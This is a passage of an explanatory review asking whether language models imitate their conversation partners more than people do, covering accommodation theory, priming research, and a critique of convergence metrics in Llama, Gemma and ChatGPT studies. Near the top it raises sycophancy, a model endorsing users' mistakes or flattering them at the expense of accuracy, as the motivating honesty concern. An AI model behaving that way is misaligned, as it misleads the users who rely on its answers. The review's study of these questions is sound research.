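# Do language models imitate their conversation partners more than people do? Evidence, causes and consequences for honesty

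## How people adapt to each other in conversation, and how models learn to converse

Accommodation means changing how one speaks or writes in response to a conversation partner. It can affect accent, speed, pauses, vocabulary, grammar and the length of a turn, and it can make a speaker sound more or less like the partner. Suppose a customer writes to a bookshop, "hiya, any chance u have the new atlas in yet?" An assistant who answers, "hiya! yep, came in today, want me to keep u one?" has adopted the customer's greeting, lower case and spelling of "you". Linguists call accommodation that makes a speaker's language more like the partner's convergence. A colleague who answers, "Good afternoon. The atlas arrived today. Would you like us to reserve a copy?" gives the same information but keeps to the shop's usual style.

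Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also converge. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) found that they often converge more than people do, but other groups using other measures have found equal or weaker convergence. Over-convergence means a higher convergence score than people have in a comparable conversation. The term describes a statistical result, whether or not the extra matching does any harm.

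Three questions follow: whether models imitate their partners more than people do when both are measured the same way in the same conversations, which part of building a model produces any excess, and whether that excess makes models less honest. Honesty is a concern because people converge partly to be liked, and a system that has learned to please might go from borrowing a user's wording to endorsing a user's mistakes. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy.

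### Communication accommodation theory

Much of the research on accommodation in people builds on work that the social psychologist Howard Giles began in the early 1970s, at first on accents and on bilingual speakers who switch languages. This work grew into communication accommodation theory, which treats the way people talk as a sign of the social distance between them. In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Ogay (2007) explain that speakers converge to reduce that distance and diverge to increase it. Speakers can also keep talking as before, whatever their partner does, which is called maintenance.

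Divergence is easiest to see when a speaker gives offence. *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) describes a 1977 experiment in which Welsh people learning Welsh sat in language laboratory booths and answered survey questions from a man with a very English accent. When he asked why they bothered with a "dying language with a dismal future", their Welsh accents were broader than when they answered a neutral question. Some began to use Welsh words in their English, and one woman fell silent for a while before conjugating a rude verb into the microphone.

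People can also make a point by maintaining their own way of speaking. In a 1984 study in Montreal, pedestrians were asked for directions in either English or French. Of the English speakers asked in French, 30 per cent replied in English, even when they knew enough French to answer. Only 3 per cent of French speakers asked in English replied in French. Giles and Ogay attribute the difference to the English-speaking minority's traditionally higher status in the city.

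On this theory, people converge mainly to win approval. People tend to like those who resemble them, so a speaker can gain goodwill by sounding like the listener. Converging also makes the conversation easier to follow. Speakers who score high on a test of their need for approval match a partner's loudness and pauses more closely than speakers who score low. Money has a similar effect. Salespeople in Taiwan converged on their customers more than the customers converged on them. But converging with one person can offend others. A student who adopts a professor's manner may impress the professor but look like a traitor to the other students.

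People can converge on some features of speech while diverging on others. In a 1988 study of conversations between men and women, Bilous and Krauss found that the women became more like the men in how much they spoke and how often they interrupted, but less like them in how much they laughed. Convergence also varies in degree. Someone who normally speaks 50 words a minute and meets a partner who speaks 100 may speed up to 75 or to 100. They may also go above 100, which Giles and colleagues call hyperconvergence. Over-convergence in models means becoming more similar to the partner than a person would, whereas a speaker who hyperconverges goes past the partner's level and becomes less similar again.

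A speaker's measurable behaviour may differ from what the speaker intends and from how the listener interprets it. In 1989, a researcher described a norm in Spain of keeping Catalan for conversations among Catalans. When Castilian speakers tried to use Catalan, Catalans often answered in Castilian. Any count of words would show these answers converging on the Castilian speakers' own language, but they kept the Castilian speakers at a distance and made them feel rebuffed.

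The same gap matters for overaccommodation, which means adjusting more than the listener finds fitting. Giles and Ogay stress that it is "a social attribution rather than a communicative given", so the same speech may seem patronising to one listener and kind to another. Their main example is the way younger people often speak to older people. This register, now usually called elderspeak, includes slow speech, exaggerated intonation, short words, endearments and "we" in place of "you". *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026) gives the example of a carer who says "we're going to put our sweater on now, aren't we?" while helping someone dress.

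Most older listeners dislike elderspeak. Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, showed 45 patients of a German hospital, averaging nearly 82 years old, two videos of the same care scene, one in neutral language and one in elderspeak. Forty patients preferred the neutral version, four had no preference and one preferred elderspeak. Agreement with the statement "I feel treated disrespectfully" averaged 1.2 out of 5 for the neutral video and 4.0 for the elderspeak video. However, the elderspeak video combined endearments, "we" and exaggerated intonation in one short script. Shaw, Ward and Weimar (2023), in *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful*, used clips of real nursing staff at work and found a much smaller difference. Their 31 older listeners rated neutral clips 1.7 out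 of 5 for patronising tone and clips with elderspeak features between 2.1 and 2.9.

How people judge this kind of speech also depends on context. One of the German patients said that a nurse could call her "my dear" once they had known each other for a long time, but not at the beginning. Giles and colleagues report that nursing-home residents who could look after themselves resented baby talk, while some much frailer residents found it comforting. García adds that shorter, simpler sentences can help older people understand, but start to sound demeaning when spoken in a sing-song voice.

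Elderspeak also shows that overaccommodation need not involve convergence. A carer who says "our sweater" is adjusting to a stereotype of old people, not to the patient, who has probably never used the phrase that way. A score of similarity between her words and the patient's could easily come out low. Convergence can also be excessive. *Interlocutors' Age Impacts Teenagers' Online Writing Style* (2021) notes that people rarely want a partner to converge fully, and that overdone accommodation can come across as parody. A high convergence score for a model is therefore no evidence by itself that users find its manner excessive; researchers would have to ask them.

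### Priming and agreed terms

Seeking approval is one explanation for why people come to talk alike. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) proposed another, called interactive alignment, which requires no motive. It depends on priming, in which people become more likely to use a word or sentence structure they have just encountered. People use the same mental representations to understand language and to produce it, so a phrase they hear stays active and ready for use. The process is largely automatic. It affects words, grammar and the speakers' whole picture of the situation they are discussing, and alignment at one of these levels encourages alignment at the others.

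In a maze game that Garrod ran with a colleague in the 1980s, two players in separate rooms had to tell each other where they were in a maze on their screens. Some pairs came to describe positions by shape, with phrases such as "upside down T shape", while others counted along the paths, as in "two along, two up". The schemes varied between pairs, but both members of a pair ended up using the same one.

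The strongest laboratory evidence that people adapt their grammar to each other comes from picture descriptions. In experiments by Branigan and colleagues, the experimenter's accomplice described a scene either as the girl giving the book to the boy or as the girl giving the boy the book. The participant then described another picture and tended to use the same construction, even when the new picture called for a different verb. Pickering and Garrod accept that people sometimes work out what a partner knows or believes, but they think this takes effort and that speakers do it only when priming has failed to align them, or for special purposes such as deceiving someone.

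In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark had already described adaptation as more deliberate. People vary enormously in what they call things. In one of Brennan and Clark's studies, speakers in two different conversations had only a 10 per cent chance of choosing the same term for a common object. But partners who keep referring to an object within a conversation come to use the same words for it. Brennan and Clark attributed this to a "conceptual pact", a temporary agreement about how to think of the object, which does not carry over to a new partner. For example, two people who have been sorting pictures of shoes may go on saying "the loafer" to each other even after the other shoes have gone and "shoe" would do.

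Researchers debated these accounts when Pickering and Garrod's article appeared. Brennan and Metzing (2004) objected that it ignored experiments in which speakers treated different partners differently. Another commentary, *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004), argued for processes that are less automatic than priming but not fully deliberate. In their reply, *The interactive-alignment model*, Pickering and Garrod defended the small role they had given to modelling the other person.

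Nobody framed these theories for a speaker with no social motives, such as a wish to be liked or a group to stand up for, so any prediction about one is an extrapolation. If convergence depends on wanting approval, this speaker should mostly keep to its own style, and should certainly not converge more on a boss than on a subordinate. If convergence comes from priming, the missing motives make no difference. The speaker should converge on everyone alike, in grammar as well as vocabulary, most strongly just after hearing a phrase and less as the conversation moves on. Conceptual pacts require a record of who has agreed to what, but not fondness for the partner. If convergence comes from these pacts, the speaker should mainly match names for the things under discussion, with little effect on articles and prepositions, and the matching should stop when the partner changes.

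Language models do not fit this thought experiment perfectly, because they learn from text written by people with social motives. A model could reproduce the deference in an employee's emails to a boss without having the employee's motives. So a pattern that matches accommodation theory would be far from enough to show that a model has a motive. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) takes up the related puzzle that a chatbot may prime its users even though it gives them nobody to impress.

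### How much people converge

Every claim that models converge too much depends on a human baseline, which is people's score on the same measure, ideally in the same conversations. That baseline is lower and less consistent than the theories might suggest. Proponents of interactive alignment described dialogue as "extremely repetitive" in *The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society. *Divergence in Dialogue* (Healey, Purver and Howes, 2014) tested the idea on two large collections of everyday British conversation, one with about 6,600 turns by 92 people and the other with about 95,000 turns by some 2,000 people.

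They compared each turn with the other speaker's five preceding turns and scored how many words and how many grammatical structures they shared. Then they built artificial conversations in which a person's real turns alternated with turns taken at random from elsewhere in the collection. They needed this comparison because any two stretches of English share some words and grammar, so a high similarity score could reflect the ordinary habits of the language rather than a response to the partner.

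People repeated only about 9 per cent of words across turns, which is 3 per cent above the chance level in the larger collection. With word repetition held constant, they shared fewer grammatical structures with the turn they were answering than with a random one, whereas priming should have produced the most repetition in the very next turn. The shortfall was 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it shrank towards zero for turns further back.

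Healey and colleagues explain this by the purpose of replies, since a good reply often takes up a word and does something new with it. When one speaker in their recordings mentions that it is Eileen's anniversary, the other answers, "Oh bugger Eileen!", repeating the name but not the grammar. The differences are small, however, and in the larger collection they appeared only for the immediately preceding turn. The analysis also averages over all structures, so people may well prime each other on the constructions in the picture experiments, which are rare in ordinary talk, while diverging overall. An earlier study that Healey and colleagues cite suggests that the task also matters. Speakers repeated each other's grammar more than chance when one was describing a route to the other, and less than chance in telephone conversations on set topics.

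How much people match each other's function words (pronouns, articles, prepositions and similar words that carry grammar more than topic) can vary widely between collections of dialogue. Blevins and colleagues compared real human replies with random ones in three sets of English dialogues, using nine classes of function words. People matched the preceding turn more than chance on eight classes in radio interviews, five in everyday dialogues written by learners of English, and only one, auxiliary verbs, in film scripts. They reused their partner's other words and proper names more than chance in all three sets, but matched the length of their partner's turns only in the learners' dialogues. None of the three sets contained spontaneous conversation, and in film scripts one screenwriter writes both speakers.

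Speakers do not reliably become more alike as a conversation goes on, either. In 500 recorded telephone calls, Chen and colleagues found that the partners' use of function words grew less similar over the call (p = 0.022), though the evidence was weaker when they used the similarity of speakers from different calls as a baseline (p = 0.055). The partners may have settled into different roles, with one telling a story and the other listening. *Interpersonal Agreement and Disagreement During Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2021) also reports no consistent convergence in pronunciation, but the researchers suspect that their fixed 15-second turns disrupted it.

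A model could therefore imitate its partner more than people do in film scripts, but only as much as people do in radio interviews, without any change in its own behaviour. Imitating more than chance would predict is also different from imitating more than people do. The speakers in Healey and colleagues' recordings repeated their partners' grammar less than chance would predict, so a model that did so at exactly the chance level would repeat more than they did.

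### Where a model could acquire the habit

A language model is a neural network that takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. In pretraining, developers show it an enormous quantity of text and gradually adjust it to give the actual next word a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no training as an assistant. It is never instructed to match anyone, but the text includes interviews, novels and forum threads in which people converge, and learning this pattern makes its predictions more accurate. Documents of every kind also repeat their own names, phrases and spelling, so predicting that what has just occurred will occur again improves accuracy too. Blevins and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes models stay close to the wording in front of them and that later training, which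 encourages new information, weakens this tendency. They consider this explanation likely but did not train models to test it.

Next, in instruction tuning, developers train the base model on requests paired with good answers, and it learns to reply as an assistant instead of, say, extending a list of questions. The example answers could increase or reduce convergence. If they all have the same courteous, well-punctuated manner, the model learns to keep that manner whatever the user writes, like the bookshop assistant who said "Good afternoon". If they tend to restate the question before answering it, the model learns to echo the user's wording.

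Developers usually follow this with preference training, in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare replies to the same request and judge which is better. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model towards replies that the separate model scores highly. This is the closest parallel in a model's training to Giles's approval motive. Suppose raters slightly favour replies in their own style, choosing them in 55 comparisons out of 100. Training for the highest score can turn this slight preference into a fixed habit, although developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Raters may just as well prefer a neutral, professional tone, in which case the same process would reduce matching.

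Decoding is the rule a system uses to pick words from the trained model's probabilities. Its main setting is the temperature. At a temperature T above zero, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose people answer "hiya" with "hiya" 60 per cent of the time and with "hello" otherwise, and a model has learned these figures exactly. At a temperature of 1, it will write "hiya" in 60 per cent of its replies, as people do. At 0.5 the share rises to 69 per cent, and a system that always picks the most likely word will write "hiya" every time. In both of these last cases the system converges more than people do, even though the model learned the human pattern perfectly. If "hiya" were the less common reply, a low temperature would make the system converge less than people do.

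Finally, the way a chatbot converses depends on instructions, often called the system prompt, that the company running it places before the user's first message. Users typically never see these instructions, which can tell the model to be brief, avoid slang or match the user's tone. They don't change the trained network, so the company can rewrite them quickly, whereas removing a habit learned in pretraining or preference training takes further training.

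All of these influences shape a commercial assistant's replies at once, and a user cannot tell them apart from the replies alone. To separate them, researchers have to vary one and hold the others constant. They can remove the system prompt or run the same model at several temperatures. When a developer releases both a base model and its instruction-tuned version for download, researchers can also give both the same unfinished conversation and compare how each continues it.

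## Putting a model in one speaker's place in human dialogues

Blevins and colleagues ran this comparison on eight base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. Four of the pairs are from Meta's Llama 3 family, released in 2024, and four are from Google's Gemma 3 family, released in 2025. The models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The researchers gave each model the opening of a conversation between two people and had it take over from one of them. They also had what that person actually said at that point, so they could score the model and the person against the same preceding turn.

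### How the replacement works

The researchers took 707 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues by learners of English, 1,000 from film scripts and 1,000 from interviews on the American radio network NPR. Each model read the first five turns of a conversation and wrote the sixth. The seventh turn came from the original conversation, the model wrote the eighth, and so on to the end. Each model wrote 10,766 replies, including 6,568 in the interviews, which were the longest conversations.

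In an example from Blevins and colleagues' conference talk, two people are discussing a match, and one says, "That would've been a big mistake." The other person replied, "Definitely. Best game of the season so far." The model replied, "No kidding. I almost missed the best part!" As a second control, the researchers take a turn from an unrelated conversation, such as "I think I left my jacket there." They score all three against the first speaker's line.

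The partner's lines never change, which makes the conversations slightly unnatural. From the seventh turn on, the partner is answering what the original speaker said, but the model may have said something else. This affects all of a model's replies except the first in each conversation. In the radio interviews, that is 85 per cent of its replies. The mismatch probably favours the human baseline, because if the partner adapts, it is to the original speaker's wording.

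Each model received a prompt to continue the conversation, with the two speakers labelled as a user and an assistant, whatever their roles. In one dialogue, the "assistant" is a hotel guest ordering breakfast. When asked what time to bring it, the guest said, "About seven thirty", and the 3-billion-parameter base Llama wrote, "At 7:30 AM." The "assistant" label might prompt an instruction-tuned model to respond helpfully, even when it is playing the guest.

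The researchers set the temperature to 0.4 and let the models choose only among the most likely words that together held 80 per cent of the probability. They also cut every reply at 40 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An average turn is well within that limit in DailyDialog (13 words) and the film scripts (11), but exceeds it in the radio interviews (48).

### Four measures of similarity

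Two of the four measures use a formula called language style matching, or LSM:

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the values of a feature in the two turns. If pronouns make up 0.2 of the words in one turn and 0.1 in the other, the difference is 0.1 and the sum is 0.3, so the score is 1 − 0.33, or 0.67. Equal rates score 1. If only one turn has pronouns, the difference equals the sum and the score is 0, even if that turn has just one pronoun in fifty words.

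For the length measure, a and b are the lengths of the two turns. For function words, a and b are the proportions of each turn's words that belong to a given class. The classes come from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), word lists that psychologists use to sort and count words. The researchers scored nine classes, including articles, conjunctions, negations and quantifiers such as "some" and "all", and averaged the results.

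When neither turn contains any words from a class, the formula divides zero by zero. *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025), a review of 25 ways to measure this kind of matching, gives the usual solution, which is to add a small constant to the denominator. The fraction then equals zero and the score is 1, so two turns that both lack a class count as a perfect match. Blevins and colleagues treat such cases the same way. In their talk, they compare "I didn't think it would work" with "She never told me the truth" and list quantifiers among the points of high agreement, because neither sentence has any.

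The third measure counts the names and other proper nouns that a reply shares with the preceding turn. The fourth, token novelty, is the proportion of a reply's words that did not appear in the preceding turn, so a lower score means more convergence. The formula printed in the paper gives the proportion of repeated words instead. But the tables must report the proportion of new words, because random turns score higher than the original speakers' turns in all three sets, and random turns should repeat less than real replies do.

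### How the models scored

Pairing each of 16 models with three sets of dialogues gives 48 settings. In all 48, the models' turns shared more names with the preceding turn than random turns did, and in 41 they had significantly fewer new words. The models' average function-word score was higher than that of random turns in 44 settings, and the other four all involved instruction-tuned models.

Models converged more than people did on token novelty in 38 settings (79.2 per cent), on length in 30 (62.5 per cent) and on names in 17 (35.4 per cent). These percentages don't show how large the differences were, and the settings are far from independent, since the models come from two families and responded to the same conversations. The scores are more informative, and the table gives their range across the eight models of each type.

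| Measure | Dialogues | Random turn | Original speaker | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function-word match | DailyDialog | 0.505 | 0.538 | 0.566–0.579 | 0.493–0.570 |
| | Film scripts | 0.523 | 0.532 | 0.580–0.594 | 0.465–0.557 |
| | NPR | 0.480 | 0.530 | 0.516–0.533 | 0.519–0.538 |
| Proportion of new words | DailyDialog | 0.789 | 0.757 | 0.657–0.687 | 0.696–0.761 |
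| | Film scripts | 0.790 | 0.756 | 0.635–0.675 | 0.671–0.728 |
| | NPR | 0.589 | 0.586 | 0.444–0.523 | 0.569–0.680 |
| Shared names per reply | DailyDialog | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.014–0.022 | 0.037–0.067 |
| | Film scripts | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.028–0.039 | 0.056–0.102 |
| | NPR | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.106–0.145 | 0.152–0.267 |

In DailyDialog, the base models match their partner's function words more than people do, by about as much as people exceed random turns. In the film scripts, the models' lead over people is several times larger than the gap between people and random turns, mainly because the characters barely exceed chance. In the radio interviews, models and people hardly differ on average.

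Base models generally converged more than their instruction-tuned versions, which fits the researchers' suspicion about pretraining. The exception was names, which base models repeated about as often as people did in DailyDialog and the film scripts, while all eight instruction-tuned models repeated them at least twice as often. The results differed again in the interviews, where base models repeated less than 60 per cent as many names as people did, and seven of the eight instruction-tuned models used more new words than people.

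Larger models tended to converge slightly less, but the trend was not statistically significant. Each of these tests compared only eight models, so a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant.

### When absence counts as agreement

A high function-word score could mean that a model adapts to its partner, or that it rarely uses the words in question with any partner. In one DailyDialog conversation, a customer buying roses says, "I will take ten." The original florist asked, "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?" The 70-billion-parameter base Llama wrote, "Do you want them delivered?" Because the customer's line has no quantifier, the florist's "some" scores 0 for quantifiers and the model's reply, which also has none, scores 1, although nothing in the reply suggests that the model was imitating the customer.

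A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 30 per cent of preceding turns contain a quantifier, that the score averages 0.6 when both turns contain one, and that a replier who ignores the partner uses quantifiers in 40 per cent of replies. Both turns will lack a quantifier 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6), and these pairs score 1. Both will have one 12 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.4), and these score 0.6 on average. The other pairs score 0, so the expected score is 0.42 + 0.07, or 0.49.

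If the same replier uses quantifiers in only 25 per cent of replies, both turns will lack a quantifier 52.5 per cent of the time and both will contain one 7.5 per cent of the time. The expected score rises to 0.57, so the replier looks more accommodating than before despite still ignoring the partner completely.

More generally, let p be the proportion of preceding turns that contain a class of words, q the proportion of replies that contain it, and m the average score when both do. A replier who ignores the partner will score

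(1 − p)(1 − q) + mpq

Using the class less often raises this score when p, the share of preceding turns that contain the class, is below 1/(1 + m), and lowers it when p is above that threshold. With m at 0.6, the threshold is 62.5 per cent.

Only 27 per cent of the DailyDialog turns used for comparison contain a quantifier, well below the turning point. Quantifiers also show the base models' largest lead over people, at 0.69 to 0.70 against 0.59. Blevins and colleagues found that the largest base Llama used fewer quantifiers than people in 28.6 per cent of cases when the preceding turn had one, and in 24.1 per cent when it had none. A model that was adapting should have used fewer than people mainly when its partner used none. The researchers accept that the apparent over-convergence comes at least partly from a general shortage of uncommon words. The low temperature may contribute to that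 shortage.

Quantifiers also contribute heavily to the overall finding. According to the paper, models over-converged on individual function-word classes in 10.4 to 56.25 per cent of settings. But its tables show a significant excess for quantifiers in 36 of the 48 settings (75 per cent), more than for any other class.

Instruction-tuned models show the same problem in reverse. When a shop assistant in DailyDialog says that the medicine is on a shelf, the largest base Gemma replies, "Thank you." Its instruction-tuned version replies, "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The shop assistant used no conjunction, so the base model's reply scores 1 for conjunctions and the instruction-tuned model's reply scores 0 because it contains "And". Across DailyDialog, the instruction-tuned version used more conjunctions than the original speaker in 47.0 per cent of replies, and more than the base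 version in 59.1 per cent. Its conjunction score was 0.41, against 0.50 for people and 0.49 for random turns.

In the worked example, raising the replier's rate from 40 to 60 per cent lowers the expected score from 0.49 to 0.39. A model that often starts sentences with "and" can therefore score below chance without trying to sound different from its partner. This also weakens the comparison between the two types of model. If base models use too few of these words and instruction-tuned models too many, their scores will differ even if both ignore their partners equally.

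Researchers who study people had already encountered this problem. Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016), in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, objected that LSM ignores how someone usually talks, so two people with similar habits score highly even if neither adapts to the other. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, pointed to very short turns. If someone says only "What?", which contains no article, a partner who uses an article in reply is hardly diverging from them.

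Romero, Swaab and colleagues (2015), in *Mimicry Is Presidential*, removed a speaker's habits from the score. They studied 26 American presidential debates and considered LSM unsuitable for them because the rate of a word class in short statements is very often zero. Instead, they recorded whether each class appeared at all, then compared the real debate with 10,000 versions with the turns shuffled. Shuffling doesn't change how often a candidate uses a word class, such as quantifiers, so only a response to the preceding turn can make the real debate differ from the shuffled versions. Their scores correlated with turn-by-turn LSM at 0.62, so the two measures overlap but can rank speakers quite differently.

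The random turns in the study of language models came from other people, so they cannot control for a model's own habits. The right comparison would be with the model's own replies, shuffled between conversations. Blevins and colleagues have published these replies, so anyone could run this test without generating new text.

### Reply length and the radio interviews

Length can also distort these scores, since a longer turn is more likely to contain a word of any given class. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, analysed more than 51,000 turns from US Supreme Court hearings and more than 30,000 from discussions among Wikipedia editors. In both, long turns tended to get long replies. Gao and colleagues measured matching by how much one speaker's use of a word class helps to predict whether the reply will contain it. Once they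 allowed for length, lawyers' matching of judges fell by a factor of about 6.7 for impersonal pronouns and 4.8 for articles, and judges' matching of lawyers practically disappeared for five of the eight classes.

The 40-token limit makes length a particular problem in the radio interviews, where many of the original turns were longer than any model could write. A shorter reply is more likely to contain no words from a given class. Under the formula above, this should raise a model's score on rare classes and lower it on common ones, and the results fit that pattern. All sixteen models scored above people on negations (0.77 to 0.82 against 0.62) and on quantifiers, and below people on prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and impersonal pronouns. These differences largely cancel out, so the models' average is close to people's. The similar averages in the interviews therefore don't show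 that models adapt as people do, just as the models' higher scores in DailyDialog don't show that they over-converge.

Token novelty may also depend on the length of a reply. The program the researchers used to split the turns treats punctuation marks as separate tokens. If they left these in, "Thank you." has three tokens and shares the full stop with almost any statement, so a third of it counts as repeated. That is about the same as the average for base models in DailyDialog. Short replies could account for some of the gap between base models and people, though the published averages don't show how much.

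The length results have a more basic fault. In the Blevins and colleagues preprint, all sixteen models have the same length scores for the film scripts as for the radio interviews, to five decimal places. This cannot be a coincidence, because the human scores for the two sets differ (0.587 and 0.459). Their paper in the March 2026 conference proceedings has the same numbers. Presumably one column replaced the other, but readers cannot tell from the tables which one is correct.

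This undermines the claim that models match their partner's length more than people do in 62.5 per cent of settings. Sixteen of the thirty settings behind that figure come from the radio interviews. DailyDialog is the only set with its own length scores, and only four of the sixteen models scored higher than people on it. These scores also need checking, because the base and instruction-tuned versions of the largest Llama have identical scores.

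### Names and speaker roles

The excess in repeated names is harder to explain away, because two turns share a name only if both contain it. The paper calls this measure a percentage, but the talk by Blevins and colleagues defines it as the number of shared names, and multiplying the printed averages by the number of replies gives whole numbers. In DailyDialog, people repeated 28 names from the preceding turn in 1,918 replies, and random turns repeated one. Base models repeated 26 to 42, and instruction-tuned models 71 to 129. In the film scripts, people repeated 62 names in 2,280 replies, and instruction-tuned models 127 to 233.

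Even so, a raw count favours longer replies, which have more room for names. A reply of 40 tokens is around two or three times as long as the average turn in these two sets. Length may also help explain the opposite result in the radio interviews, where people's turns were longer and they repeated 1,697 names in 6,568 replies. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest instruction-tuned Llama repeated 1,752 names there despite the limit. Repeating a name is also different from adopting someone's style, since a speaker may do it to stay on the subject, address the partner or show that they were listening.

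Blevins and colleagues also tested whether models just copy the most recent text. They compared each model's first reply, the sixth turn, with the five earlier turns. The partner had spoken the first, third and fifth turns, and the person the model replaced had spoken the second and fourth. The original speakers' sixth turns resembled their own earlier turns more than their partner's, so their similarity scores rose and fell from one turn to the next. The models' scores followed the same pattern on most measures, which shows that the models distinguished between the speakers and replied more like the person they replaced than like the partner.

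In these dialogues each model has two people to imitate, and it matches the person it replaces more closely than its partner, which complicates the idea that a model imitates whoever it is talking to. Names are again the exception. The models shared far more names with the fifth turn, the one immediately before their reply, than with earlier turns, and this increase was larger than in people. The models seem to choose function words that fit the role they have taken on, but to repeat names their partner has just mentioned.

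When a user opens a new conversation, no human has already spoken in the chatbot's role for it to copy. The researchers leave open whether a model would keep to a distinct role without that example. None of their dialogues involved a person asking a machine for information, and the partners could not react to what the models wrote. The researchers recommend testing the results with real users and on models larger than 70 billion parameters.

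## Real ChatGPT conversations: two measures, opposite verdicts

WildChat is a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Users got free access and in return let researchers record what they wrote. Unlike the speakers in film scripts and radio interviews, they could respond to the model's replies.

Two studies of these logs reached opposite conclusions about convergence. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that ChatGPT over-converges on its users in eight languages. *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) found that it matches them less closely than people match each other. Both analysed replies from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in 2023 and early 2024.

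### The coordination score

Terra Blevins also led the study in which models took over one speaker's part in human dialogues. For the ChatGPT logs, Blevins chose a measure that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee had used on film dialogue. It shows how much likelier a reply is to contain a feature when the preceding turn contained it:

coordination score = P(reply has the feature | preceding turn has it) − P(reply has the feature)

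Suppose a chatbot answers 100 messages, and 60 of its replies contain a negation, such as "not" or "never". Twenty of the messages contain a negation, and so do 16 of the replies to them. The chatbot therefore uses negations in 80 per cent of its replies to these messages and 60 per cent of its replies overall, so its score is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. A score of zero means the preceding turn makes no difference, and a negative score means divergence.

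The subtraction corrects one fault of language style matching, which counts it as a match when neither speaker uses quantifiers, even if the model rarely uses them with anyone. Each speaker also gets a separate score, so researchers can measure how far users converge on the model too.

Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each language, with two to ten exchanges apiece, an exchange being one message and its reply. The features were the same nine classes of function words as in the earlier study and the 100 most common nouns in each collection. In most languages, Blevins kept only nouns with a synonym in a standard database, so that each one represented a choice of word. For a human baseline, Blevins used DailyDialog and the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people with computer problems ask others for help in a chat channel. These are the English scores, with function words in order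 of ChatGPT's score:

| Feature | ChatGPT | Its users | DailyDialog | Ubuntu, people seeking help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.104 |
| Function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.012 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Quantifiers | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Adverbs | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.018 |
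| Impersonal pronouns | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| Articles | 0.041 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Conjunctions | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.025 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Prepositions | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.019 |

ChatGPT scores about twice as high as its users on function words and three times as high on nouns. The people giving help in the Ubuntu channel, whose role is closest to ChatGPT's, score only 0.020 on function words and 0.103 on nouns. ChatGPT's users score about as high as people talking to other people, and Blevins concludes that users accommodate a chatbot much as they would a person.

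ChatGPT has the higher average, but people in DailyDialog score higher on four of the nine word classes: quantifiers, articles, conjunctions and prepositions. Negations alone account for about three-quarters of ChatGPT's lead. Without them, the averages would be 0.050 for ChatGPT and 0.041 for DailyDialog.

ChatGPT scores higher than its users in all eight languages. Its average score on function words ranges from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, while its users' average ranges from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian. The Italian averages are high partly because the Italian word lists cover only five of the nine classes, and one of those, quantifiers, scores 0.337 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's noun score ranges from 0.360 in Turkish to 0.590 in Chinese. Its lead relative to its users' scores is smallest in English, for both nouns and function words. But both human baselines are in English,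 so in the other seven languages the study compares ChatGPT only with its own users.

Neither users nor the model consistently converge more as the conversation goes on. Blevins tested for a trend in each language, separately for users and the model and for nouns and function words. Ten of the 32 trends were significant, but some were upward and others downward. In Russian, for example, both sides' function-word scores increased, while in Portuguese both declined.

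### What long replies do to the score

Based on the paper's totals, an English exchange in Blevins's WildChat sample averages about 430 tokens. The average is 28 in DailyDialog and 40 in the Ubuntu channel. ChatGPT's long replies probably account for most of the difference. In a sample of later WildChat conversations, Chen and colleagues found that the median user message had 18 words and the median reply had 271.

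A 271-word reply will almost certainly contain a preposition, whatever the user wrote. If 97 per cent of replies contain one, the coordination score cannot exceed 0.03, because the rate can rise by only three percentage points. This cap probably explains why ChatGPT scores lowest on prepositions and highest on negations, which are rarer and so have more room to increase. It also means that DailyDialog's higher scores on prepositions and articles are not evidence that people adapt more than ChatGPT does.

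With rarer words, length has the opposite effect. If anyone answering a question about a file uses the word "file" at random, once every hundred words on average, a 13-word answer will contain it 12 per cent of the time and a 270-word answer 93 per cent of the time. ChatGPT's noun score is about three times that of people in DailyDialog, but its replies are many times longer, so it may repeat its partner's nouns less often per word than they do.

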